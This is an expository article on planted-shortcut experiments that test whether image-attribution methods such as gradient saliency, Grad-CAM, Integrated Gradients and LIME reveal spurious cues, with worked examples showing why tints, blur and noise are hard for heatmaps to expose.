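# Planted-shortcut tests of image explanations on cues such as tint, blur and noise

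## What a planted-shortcut test is and which cues have no location

A planted-shortcut test is an experiment on methods that explain image classifiers' decisions. The experimenters add a false cue, such as a small text tag in a corner, to the training images of one class and train a classifier on the altered data. They confirm that the classifier relies on the cue, then check whether an explanation method reveals it. Researchers have run such tests on radiographs, photographs of birds and dogs, and simple drawn shapes. Methods that find a text tag often do much worse when the cue is blur, a change of hue or noise.

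The false cue is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Many papers call it a spurious signal. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected cases that arose by accident in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. One network seemed to recognize cows well but failed on cows away from grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

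Ordinary testing does not catch a model's reliance on a shortcut, because the test images usually come from the same place as the training images and contain the same shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. It had learned positions, and nothing in its training data indicated that shape was the intended cue.

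An attribution method scores each pixel or region of an image for its contribution to the model's output, and the picture made from those scores is called a heatmap or saliency map. The hope is that a person looking at the heatmap of an X-ray will notice that the metal token is highlighted. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) recounts a famous success in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used their method LIME in 2016 to show that a classifier was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. Heatmaps are mainly useful for finding artifacts that nobody thought of. An engineer who already suspects a particular artifact hardly needs one, since she can compare the model's predictions with and without the artifact. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021)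 makes this observation and adds that nobody can anticipate every artifact in a real dataset.

But those are also the cases where nobody can check the heatmap. Suppose the map for a pneumonia classifier highlights the lungs. The classifier may use the lungs, or it may use the token and the method missed it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that no empirical evaluation they could think of could separate the side effects of altering the images from a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method. Judging the maps by eye does not help much either. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, preferred their own method partly because its maps looked more coherent, but conceded that the scattered specks in noisier maps might accurately reflect what the network does. Zhou and colleagues reasonably reply that it is unclear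 why a correct heatmap should look smooth.

Planting the cue avoids this problem. The experimenters know which pixels they changed, and if they can also show that the model depends on the change, a heatmap that doesn't highlight those pixels is wrong. To show this dependence, Adebayo and colleagues measure how often adding the cue flips a prediction (the spurious score), while Zhou and colleagues reassign the labels so that little or nothing except the cue predicts them.

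### A white square on the automobiles

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, has about the smallest complete example. He trains a network to tell cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny color photographs, with 300 training images per class. He then paints a white square, 5 pixels by 5, in the top-left corner of every automobile in the training set and on none of the cats, and trains a second network on those images. Their test accuracies come out like this:

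| Network | Clean test images | Marked test images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with the square | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The square barely changes the first network's accuracy. The second network is 35 percentage points more accurate with the square than without it, and without it classifies little more than half the images correctly in a two-way choice. If both were tested only on marked images, the second would look like the better model.

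Birchfield then draws two kinds of heatmap for each network: gradient saliency, which works pixel by pixel, and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from a late layer. For each test image, he checks whether the brightest point of the map falls inside the square. Both methods pass easily. With the shortcut network and marked images, the brightest point is inside the square 96% of the time for gradient saliency and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. With the other network, the figure is 0% for both. The square covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so a point placed at random would land there about 2.4% of the time.

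On clean images without the white square, the shortcut network's heatmap still peaks in that corner 56% of the time for gradient saliency and 92% for Grad-CAM. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favor because the map reveals the shortcut even when its trigger is missing. This argument has some merit, since a model can legitimately treat the absence of a mark as evidence for the other class, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so an empty corner may matter to the prediction. But a person who didn't know about the white square would see an ordinary patch of sky or carpet highlighted and would have to guess why.

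The example is more an illustration than evidence. It involves one network of each kind and one very conspicuous cue, and according to the preface, an AI model wrote the course notes and then distilled the book from them. It is useful here because it shows every step, including the step that will fail for other cues. The whole check depends on the cue being in a corner that can be pointed to.

### Where a cue sits

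The white square is a localized cue, a small object at a definite place. So is the "MGH" hospital tag that Adebayo and colleagues paste onto hand radiographs of children before puberty. Zhou and colleagues use a watermark, the letters "IMG" followed by four random digits, placed at random inside a fixed rectangle. Because the rectangle is fixed, they still know which region the heatmap should highlight.

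A regional appearance cue changes how a large part of the image looks without adding a new object. Zhou and colleagues blur everything outside a circle, as a photographer might to set off the subject, or dim the middle of the picture. They also shift the hue inside a vertical stripe, which imitates an error in converting between color formats, or replace some of the pixels in a stripe with random colors. Adebayo and colleagues blur the background. In all of these images, the bird or hand and most of its surroundings are still there, but some of the pixel values have changed.

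A whole-image cue covers every pixel, so no part of the image lies outside it. One example is a tint over an entire photograph. Another is the Gaussian noise that Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) add to every pixel in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, where they also use two localized cues, a corner square and a vertical stripe. With a whole-image cue, every heatmap passes Birchfield's check, even a random one, because its peak always lies inside the changed region. The measure used by Zhou and colleagues, the share of attribution that falls within the changed region, has the same limit. It is always 100% when the region is the whole image, and they require their manipulations to be local.

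Much of the discussion uses imprecise terms for these cues. Adebayo and colleagues call their background blur "non-visible", but anybody can see a blurred background. Some shortcuts are hard for people to see, such as the high-frequency patterns that Geirhos and colleagues say networks pick up. The same paper by Adebayo and colleagues more accurately describes all three of its cues as "spatially localized". For the blur, the experimenters know exactly which pixels they changed. "Non-spatial" is also a poor name for the hue shift of Zhou and colleagues, because the shift stays inside its stripe.

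The best-known tests on blur and hue confine the change to a known region, so the heatmap has a correct area to highlight. If a method fails such a test, the lack of a location cannot explain the failure. These tests do not directly measure how a method would handle a tint over the entire picture.

### The methods under test

Most attribution methods in these experiments are either gradient methods or perturbation methods. Gradient methods use calculus to compute how the score for a class responds to very small changes in the pixels. Perturbation methods change or hide parts of the image and record how the output changes.

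The input gradient is the simplest method of the first family. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass computes them all. In a color image, each pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the method keeps the largest in absolute value. This method is the "gradient saliency" in the white-square example.

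Raw gradients make speckled pictures. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to average. If $M_c(x)$ is the gradient map of image $x$ for class $c$, SmoothGrad computes

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big),$$

that is, it adds fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image $n$ times and takes the mean of the $n$ maps. Both Zhou and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues use 50 noisy copies. (This noise belongs to the explanation method and has nothing to do with noise as a planted cue.)

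Integrated Gradients answers a different complaint, which is that a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the entire output. Their method therefore picks a neutral baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image:

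$$\text{IntegratedGrads}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $i$ indexes the pixels. The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output from the black image to the real one. Because of the factor in front, a pixel that is as black as the baseline gets a score of zero, however the model uses it.

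*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which alters the backward pass. Networks of this kind contain many units called ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation also discards negative values at these units in the backward pass, so only positive contributions remain. Smilkov and colleagues found that it produced the sharpest pictures of the methods they compared, but that it was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background.

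Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues in 2017, also uses gradients, but takes them at a late convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. The layer's output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map is coarse, and software stretches it to the size of the image.

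LIME is the standard perturbation method. It cuts the image into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), hides different combinations of them, and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output based on which patches remain. Each patch's score is the size of its coefficient.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and treats pixels or patches as the players. The calculation switches features from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order of switching. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels and far too many orders to try them all, so practical versions estimate the average. GradientSHAP, the version that Zhou and colleagues ran, estimates it from gradients. SHAP is by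 definition a perturbation method, but their SHAP results come from a procedure that combines perturbation with gradients.

These methods can disagree even when all of them work as intended. For example, a function might return the smaller of two inputs, which both have a baseline of 0 and have actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because only the smaller number limits the result. The Shapley rule gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues work through this example and admit that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective. A planted cue avoids much of this disagreement, since no sensible rule should give most of the credit to pixels the model doesn't need.

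Two other kinds of explanation don't produce a map, so in principle they also apply to cues without a location. Concept explanations, usually made with TCAV, score how sensitive a model is to a named property, such as "hospital tag". Training-example explanations, often made with influence functions, rank the training images by their effect on a given prediction.

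## Planting the cue, proving reliance and fixing the right answer

A network can train on images with a planted cue and never use it. For example, the radiographs of children before puberty carry the "MGH" tag, but the bones also indicate the child's age, so a network that uses only the bones may do as well as one that uses the tag. A heatmap for the bones-only network is correct if it doesn't highlight the tag. Experimenters therefore need to show that the network relies on the cue and decide which pixels a correct map would highlight.

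Instead of planting cues, some researchers delete the pixels that a heatmap scores highest and check whether the prediction changes. Zhou and colleagues show how this can fail, using a model that answers "yes" if either of two marks is present. When an image has both, deleting one leaves the answer unchanged, so whichever mark is deleted first looks useless. Retraining the model after the deletion doesn't solve the problem. If another feature allows the same accuracy, the retrained model can use that one, and the feature that the original model depended on looks unimportant.

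### Adding the cue and counting the switches

Adebayo and colleagues plant each cue with a contamination function, $\mathrm{SCF}(x, y, c)$, which takes an image $x$, its label $y$ and a cue $c$, and returns the image that goes into the training set. The function depends on the label because only one class gets the cue. For example, it adds the hospital tag to the pre-puberty radiographs and returns those of the other four age groups unchanged. The labels don't change, and the network trains as usual.

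To check the result, they take images without the cue and set aside those that the model already assigns to the cue's class. They add the cue to the rest and count how many switch to that class. The share that switches is the spurious score:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big[\,f(\mathrm{SCF}(x,y,c)) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\,\big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the model predicts for image $x$, and $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. For this measurement, the function adds the cue to images of every class.

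In an invented example, a model classifies 500 untagged hand radiographs and assigns 100 of them to the pre-puberty class. The experimenters exclude those 100, because a tag can't switch them to a class they are already in. They add a tag to each of the other 400, and the model assigns 372 of them to pre-puberty. Its spurious score is 372/400, or 0.93. Another model, trained on clean radiographs, switches to pre-puberty on only 12 of 400 images, so its score is 0.03.

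Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85 for one of their cues. A normal model must score below 0.1 for all three cues and every class, which means fifteen scores for five age groups. A model at 0.5 is neither, and leaving it out is sensible because nobody could say what its heatmap should look like. They train five models of each category from different random seeds and average the results. The normal models are also a useful control. Blurring an image or pasting something onto it might change any network's prediction, but the normal models' low scores make it unlikely that this general effect explains the spurious models' changes in prediction.

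A score of 0.93 means that the model nearly always follows the tag when it conflicts with the bones, but not that the model needs the tag. The same model may classify untagged radiographs well, and on a tagged pre-puberty hand, where the tag and the bones agree, it may use both. Yet Adebayo and colleagues define the correct explanation as one that gives all the relevance to the cue. That standard is fair for a model with a score near 1, whose prediction hardly depends on the bones once a tag is present. It is less fair for a model at 0.86, where the bones still decide the outcome in one case out of seven.

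### When the cue is enough but not necessary

An earlier test had the same gap. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird placed on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network was still 97% accurate on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. The researchers concluded that it had learned the backgrounds, and that an ideal heatmap would give all its weight to the background.

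They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with this ideal using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08. Both are variants of SmoothGrad; the first squares the averaged gradients, and the second takes their variance. The researchers also tried a more lenient mask, which weights the ideal one by each method's own heatmap of the empty background. Every method then scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad rose from second-to-last to first, with 0.98.

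The paper treats both sets of scores as evidence that the methods identify the background. But the lenient mask is a weak standard because part of it comes from the method being tested. A method that produces similar maps with and without the animal will score well against it even if those maps are poor. VarGrad's jump also shows how much a method's score can depend on what the experimenters count as correct.

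Zhou and colleagues also reject the ideal mask. They trained a model on the same data and found that it reached high accuracy on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on the two together. Such a network can use either the background or the animal, so a heatmap that highlights the dog may be correct even though the test would mark it wrong.

The appendix by Zhou and colleagues adds an objection about outlines. A heatmap that is bright everywhere except on the dog has a dog-shaped hole in it. The edge of the hole is the dog's outline, and a network could recognize a dog from its outline. Even a perfect match with the ideal mask therefore doesn't establish that the animal played no part. (The 97% figure escapes this objection, since those skies and forests had no animals cut out of them.)

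Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had been more careful about how much they claimed to know. Their benchmark, BAM, doesn't require the exact importance of any feature, only that a feature matters more to one model than to another. They pasted objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. One network learned to name the object and another learned to name the scene, from the same pictures. Then they removed either the object or the scene and measured accuracy again:

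| Network | Object in scene | Object on plain gray | Scene without object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Scene classifier | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. A correct attribution method should give the object more weight in the object classifier than in the scene classifier, but the benchmark does not specify how much more.

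Zhou and colleagues argue that pictures with parts removed are unlike anything in the training set, so a drop in accuracy may mean only that the network behaves erratically on such images. I don't think this objection much weakens the results in this table. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so a bare scene carries no information about which object belonged in it. The two figures near 10% therefore follow from the design, regardless of how the networks respond to gray backgrounds.

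The objection applies more strongly to BAM's other experiment. Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers and varied how many scene classes had a dog in every image, from bamboo forests alone to all ten. A dog identifies a bamboo forest perfectly if no other class has dogs, but it becomes less informative as more classes have them, and is useless when all ten do. They therefore expected the dog to matter less as it became more common, and checked by removing it from the bamboo-forest test images. This reduced accuracy on those images from 97% to 78% when only bamboo forests had dogs, and from 95% to 93% when every class did. Accuracy without the dog rose abruptly, from between 75% and 81% with dogs in one to six classes to 93% with dogs in seven or more.

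The 78% figure supports Zhou and colleagues' main criticism, that a model can rely on the background alone even when the planted object predicts the label perfectly. Every bamboo forest image in the training set contained the dog, but the network still recognized most bamboo forests without it because it could also use the bamboo.

Grad-CAM and the concept method TCAV followed the dog's changing importance best. Guided Backpropagation drew the dog's edges clearly regardless of how much the dog mattered. In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left the model's output almost unchanged. Most methods, but not Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, still gave the dog's region much more weight than before the dog was added in over 80% of the images. These are false alarms, the kind of error that BAM mainly measures.

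### Making the rest of the image useless

Zhou and colleagues close the gap by randomly reassigning labels before they plant the cue. In a two-class task, each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and gets the other label with probability $1-r$. They then add the cue to the images whose new label is positive.

Consider a model that doesn't use the cue. At best, it can identify the original class of every image. If it always predicts that class, it is right with probability $r$, and if it always predicts the opposite class, it is right with probability $1-r$. Its expected accuracy therefore can't exceed

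$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.8$, a model that ignores the cue can expect at most 80% accuracy. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random with respect to the original picture, so this ceiling is 50%. For more than two classes, a matrix gives the probability of each new label for each old one, and the ceiling is its largest entry. A model that uses the cue can reach 100%, so any expected accuracy above the ceiling must come from the cue.

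A real test set is finite, and a model might get lucky. If there are $N$ test images, the probability that a model without the cue reaches accuracy $p$ is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

Zhou and colleagues use 100 test images from each of two bird species, so $N = 200$, and their main experiment examines only models with over 95% accuracy. For $r = 0.5$, the probability that a model passes by luck is at most that of getting at least 190 heads in 200 tosses of a fair coin, about $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$. Luck is therefore not a concern, even though they trained 100 models and kept the 70% that passed.

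The guarantee weakens as $r$ rises. At $r = 0.9$ the same sum is about 0.008, or 1 in 120, which is no longer negligible across dozens of models. At $r = 1$ the labels are unchanged from the originals, so there is no guarantee.

The right answer also becomes less definite, because for $r$ above 0.5 the original picture carries some information and a good model may use it. Zhou and colleagues apply the Shapley rule to find the least credit that the cue should get. They treat the changed pixels as one player and all other pixels as another, with accuracy as the payoff. Accuracy is 0.5 with neither player, $p$ with the changed pixels alone or with both, and at most $r$ with the other pixels alone. Averaging over the two possible orders and dividing by the total gives the changed pixels a share of at least

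$$\frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1},$$

which is $1.5 - r$ for a perfect model. So the cue should get all the credit at $r = 0.5$, at least 70% at $r = 0.8$ and at least half at $r = 1$. They grant that other rules for dividing the credit could also be reasonable, which is a good reason to prefer the tests at $r = 0.5$.

### How the two checks compare

A high spurious score shows that adding the cue is enough to change the model's output, but not that the model needs the cue to be accurate. A bone-age model, for example, could easily have a high spurious score and still do well on untagged radiographs. Label reassignment does show that high accuracy requires the cue.

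At $r = 0.5$, however, passing the reassignment check implies a high spurious score. Coin tosses determine which images get the cue, regardless of what they show, as in a randomized trial. If a model is 95% accurate and the classes are equal in size, the share of marked images it classifies as positive and the share of unmarked images it classifies as negative must add up to at least 1.9. Adding the cue would therefore switch at least 90% of images from negative to positive. Apart from sampling error, the spurious score would be at least 0.9, above the 0.85 that Adebayo and colleagues require.

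Zhou and colleagues' design makes it much clearer what the heatmap should show, but it is less realistic. A network trained on randomly assigned labels doesn't need to learn anything about birds, and nobody would deploy it as a bird classifier. A defective model that a hospital might buy is more like the ones Adebayo and colleagues train, which have real labels to learn from as well as a tag. An explanation method that passes Zhou and colleagues' test might still perform poorly when the cue competes with real evidence.

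### The region a correct heatmap should highlight

Zhou and colleagues define the effective region of a manipulation as the set of pixels that it changes. If $q(m, x)$ is image $x$ after manipulation $m$, the region is

$$\phi_m(x) = \{\, i : [q(m,x)]_i \neq x_i \,\},$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels. Some of their cues involve chance, and for these they include every pixel that could change. The region for the watermark is therefore its whole rectangle, and the region for the noise cue is its whole stripe, even when the noise replaces as few as 2% of the pixels there.

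The absence of a cue can matter too, as with the empty corner in the white-square example. Suppose that positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom edge. A model might use only the top edge and predict "negative" whenever it finds no watermark there. A correct heatmap for a negative image would then highlight the empty top edge, and a test that accepted only the bottom edge would reject it. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the joint effective region, the union of the regions of all the manipulations in the dataset:

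$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_m \phi_m(x).$$

In this example, the right answer contains both edges. When only the positive class gets a cue, the right answer is the area that the cue occupies or, in unmarked images, would occupy. Both BAM and the bird-and-dog test have been criticized for often overlooking the possibility that the right answer is an area where the cue is absent.

To grade a heatmap, they compute its attribution percentage (Attr%), the share of the total absolute attribution that falls inside a region $F$:

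$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. With $r = 0.5$ and a nearly perfect model, Attr% for the joint effective region should be close to 100%. A model with 95% accuracy may still occasionally respond to something outside the region. Zhou and colleagues argue that this affects at most the 5% of images the model gets wrong, and that users mainly need to know what accounts for the 95% accuracy.

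They also describe the opposite test, which uses a feature unrelated to the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen images. Using the border can only hurt a model's accuracy, so the border's Attr% should fall toward zero as accuracy improves.

An Attr% score means little without the size of the region. A heatmap of random values puts about 40% of its attribution into a stripe that covers 40% of the picture, so a method that scores 45% there barely beats a random map. The same score would be impressive for a watermark rectangle that covers 5%. The gap between the scores of a random map and a perfect one shrinks as the region grows, which is already a problem for a background blur that covers all but a small circle of the picture.

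For a whole-image cue, the region contains all $D$ pixels, so the two sums in the formula are equal and every heatmap gets 100%. Zhou and colleagues use precision and recall for methods that select features instead of scoring them, but those measures don't help either. Precision, the share of selected pixels that lie in the region, is always 100% for a tint. Recall, the share of the region that the method selects, is highest for a method that selects the entire picture.

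Both checks of whether a model relies on the cue would still work for a tint. An experimenter could add the tint to clean photographs and count how many predictions change, or reassign the labels and then tint one class. But grading explanations of such a model requires a measure that doesn't need the cue to occupy a particular region, such as the Explainer Divergence Score (EDS), which Cardozo and colleagues apply to noise on every pixel.

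## Why a heatmap struggles to show a tint or a blur

Attr% can't grade a heatmap of a tint, and a person looking at the map is unlikely to notice the tint either. Two detectors simple enough to work out by hand show why. One responds to an image's redness and the other to its blur. A trained network might not compute either function, but the formulas show exactly what these detectors use, so nobody can blame a misleading map on the model.

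### A red tint over the whole image

Suppose that an image has 100 by 100 pixels and that color values run from 0 to 1. The detector's output is the mean red value,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i} r_i .$$

An object with a red value of 0.8 covers a fifth of the photograph, and the background has a red value of 0.2. The output is 0.32. A tint adds 0.1 to every red value, which raises the output to 0.42. This shift is realistic but mild, as Zhou and colleagues shift brightness by between 0.1 and 0.3. If the model classifies images with an output above 0.37 as positive, the tint alone changes the classification, and every pixel contributes equally to the change.

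The detector's gradient is 1/10,000 for every red value and zero for every green and blue value, so the map is flat. The map is the same for the photograph without the tint and for a completely black image, so it can't show whether the tint is present, although a flat map is in a sense correct for a cue that is everywhere. SmoothGrad gives the same result because it averages identical maps.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel a score equal to its red value divided by 10,000. In the tinted photograph, the object has a red value of 0.9 and the background 0.3, so an object pixel scores three times as much as a background pixel. A viewer sees a bright object on a dim background and concludes that the model recognizes the object. The scores are correct, since the object's pixels do add three times as much red relative to black, but the map shows only each pixel's total.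 It doesn't show that the tint supplied 0.1 of each red value, which is a ninth of an object pixel's score and a third of a background pixel's.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role in the model and have the same values. All 10,000 red values play the same role here. Any contrast in the map therefore comes from the photograph, not the tint.

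Hiding parts of the image doesn't help much either. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived LIME's scores for models that, like this one, are weighted sums of pixel values. The score of a patch is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u),$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the patch, $\lambda_u$ is the model's weight for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value and $\bar{\xi}_u$ is the value that replaces it when LIME hides the patch. If the replacement is black, the score for the redness detector is the patch's area times its average redness, divided by 10,000. Blacking out a 10 by 10 patch of background lowers the output by 0.003, and the same patch of object lowers it by 0.009. Six hidden object patches are enough to push the output below 0.37, which looks like good evidence that the model uses the object.

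By default, though, LIME paints a hidden patch with the patch's own average color rather than black, as *Inpainting Insights* (2026) and Garreau and Mardaoui both describe. This leaves a tint in place, and the differences in the formula cancel within each patch, so every score is exactly zero.

### The same effect from a tag

Now suppose the tint is replaced by a white tag, 10 pixels by 20, in a black corner. The output is one tenth of the mean brightness inside the tag's rectangle, so adding the tag raises the output by 0.1, just as the tint did. The gradient is 0.0005 at each of the rectangle's 200 pixels and zero everywhere else, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same values. Both methods give the object in the middle of the photograph a score of zero, however bright it is.

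The tag and the tint have equal effects on the output, but the tag covers only 2% of the pixels, while the tint covers all of them. Each tag pixel gets a score of 0.0005, while the tint adds 0.00001 to each pixel's score, fifty times less. The tint's contribution is also mixed with that of any red already in the photograph, whereas the tag's region contains only the tag.

Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME does well on a detector that outputs 1 when every pixel of a fixed shape is bright enough, and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one patch and LIME replaces patches with black, that patch scores 1 and the others score 0. If the shape straddles two patches, each scores about 0.5.

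A heatmap can also miss a cue that has a clear location. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives a black tag a score of zero, as it does any black pixel. If a solid white square exactly fills a patch, LIME's default replacement leaves it white.

### A blurred background

The Laplacian measures fine detail by comparing each pixel with its neighbors. For pixel $i$, it is the sum of the four adjacent values minus four times the pixel's own value:

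$$L_i = \sum_{j \sim i} x_j - 4x_i .$$

It is zero in a flat area and on an even slope, and large at a sharp edge. Let the blur detector's output be minus the mean squared Laplacian,

$$f(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L_i^2 ,$$

for a grayscale image of $N$ pixels. Blurring removes detail and so raises the output toward its maximum of zero. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} = -\frac{2}{N}\Big(\sum_{i \sim k} L_i - 4L_k\Big),$$

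which is the Laplacian applied a second time, apart from the factor in front. If the image is smooth around pixel $k$, all the terms in the bracket are near zero, and so is the gradient.

For example, if a vertical edge separates pixels of 0 on the left from pixels of 1 on the right, the Laplacian is 1 in the last dark column, −1 in the first bright column and 0 elsewhere. The gradient across the edge, in units of $2/N$, is −1, 3, −3, 1. Averaging each row over ten neighboring pixels turns the step into a ramp with increments of 0.1. The Laplacian then has size 0.1 at the two ends of the ramp and is 0 elsewhere. The edge's contribution to the mean squared Laplacian falls by a factor of 100, and the largest gradient falls from 3 to 0.2 in the same units. The sharp edge therefore appears fifteen times as bright on the heatmap as the same edge after blurring.

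For a photograph with everything outside a circle blurred, the map is dark over the background and bright along the edges inside the circle, which the experimenters left unaltered. The gradient correctly shows that small changes in the sharp area would affect this detector most, but the image scored high because of the blurred area.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same defect and a second one. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports the known result that, if a model's output doubles when all pixel values double, this method's scores equal the pixel value times the gradient. The blur detector's output quadruples instead, so the scores are half that product, which is still near zero wherever the image is smooth. The second defect is that the detector treats a black image as perfectly blurred, because it contains no detail. The scores must add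 up to the photograph's output minus the black image's, which is negative for any photograph with detail, so they can explain only why the photograph looks less blurred than the black image. A baseline of any other single color gives the same total.

Dimming causes a similar inversion. If a detector's output is the negative of the mean brightness, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the darkened pixels the smallest scores in absolute terms and the untouched bright pixels the largest. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a practical case in skin cancer images. Dark color is strongly associated with melanoma, but a black baseline gives a dark lesion almost no importance.

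LIME's behavior on blur is harder to predict. Painting over an in-focus patch with its average color removes detail and raises the output, so the patch tends to get a negative score. Painting over a blurred patch removes very little detail, but the paint can leave a sharp border, which lowers the output. The blurred patch may then correctly get a positive score, but partly because of the border the paint added.

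### What the display removes

Heatmap scores usually go through several more steps before display. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes the standard procedure, which it takes from SmoothGrad. The procedure sums the absolute values of the scores over the three color channels, caps the largest values at the 99th percentile, and rescales everything to run from 0 to 1.

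Smilkov and colleagues found that taking the absolute value of the gradient gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggested this was because many recognition tasks don't depend on color or illumination. For example, a ball can be darker or lighter than its background, so the sign of the gradient matters little when recognizing one. This reasoning fails when the model has learned to use color or illumination.

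For example, suppose a second detector subtracts the mean red value of the right half of the image from that of the left half. Its gradient is 1/5,000 on the left and −1/5,000 on the right. After the standard processing, its map is uniformly bright, identical to the gradient map of the redness detector. Yet a tint raises the redness detector's output by 0.1 and leaves the second detector's unchanged. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) describes a realistic case in which a model uses the background to correct for the lighting on an object. The model's output then depends on the background even if the background has no statistical connection with the label. Attribution spread over a background is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a tint as a shortcut.

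Summing attributions over the color channels hides which color mattered. Detectors of mean green and mean red have the same displayed gradient map, and on a gray photograph they also have the same Integrated Gradients map. The original gradient method keeps only the largest channel value at each pixel, which loses the same information.

The order in which a pixel's channel scores are combined also affects how clearly a tint shows. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article on Integrated Gradients, sums the scores across channels and then takes the absolute value. Consider a detector that computes mean red minus mean green, applied to a gray photograph with a slight red tint. At a pixel with a red value of 0.6 and a green value of 0.5, the two scores are 0.6 and −0.5, each divided by 10,000. Ignoring that shared divisor, summing first gives 0.1,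 which is the tint alone. Taking absolute values first gives 1.1, compared with 1.0 for the same pixel without the tint, so the tint barely changes the result. In a photograph with its own reds and greens, summing first would mix those in with the tint.

Rescaling then removes the size of the effect. In the redness example, the tint adds the same amount to every score. But after the map is rescaled so that the object has brightness 1, the tint raises the background from 0.25 to 0.33 and doesn't change the object. If the tint and the white tag had equal effects on one model's output, the tag would be fully bright and the tint would contribute about 2% of that brightness at each pixel. Some adjustment is hard to avoid, though, because without the cap and rescaling, a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black.

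*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) still takes absolute values of its maps of brain scans, smooths them and scales each to its 99th percentile. It also compares using no cutoff with cutoffs that remove at least the bottom 80% of values. This processing is sensible for finding a small lesion, but such a cutoff breaks up a cue spread over the whole scan.

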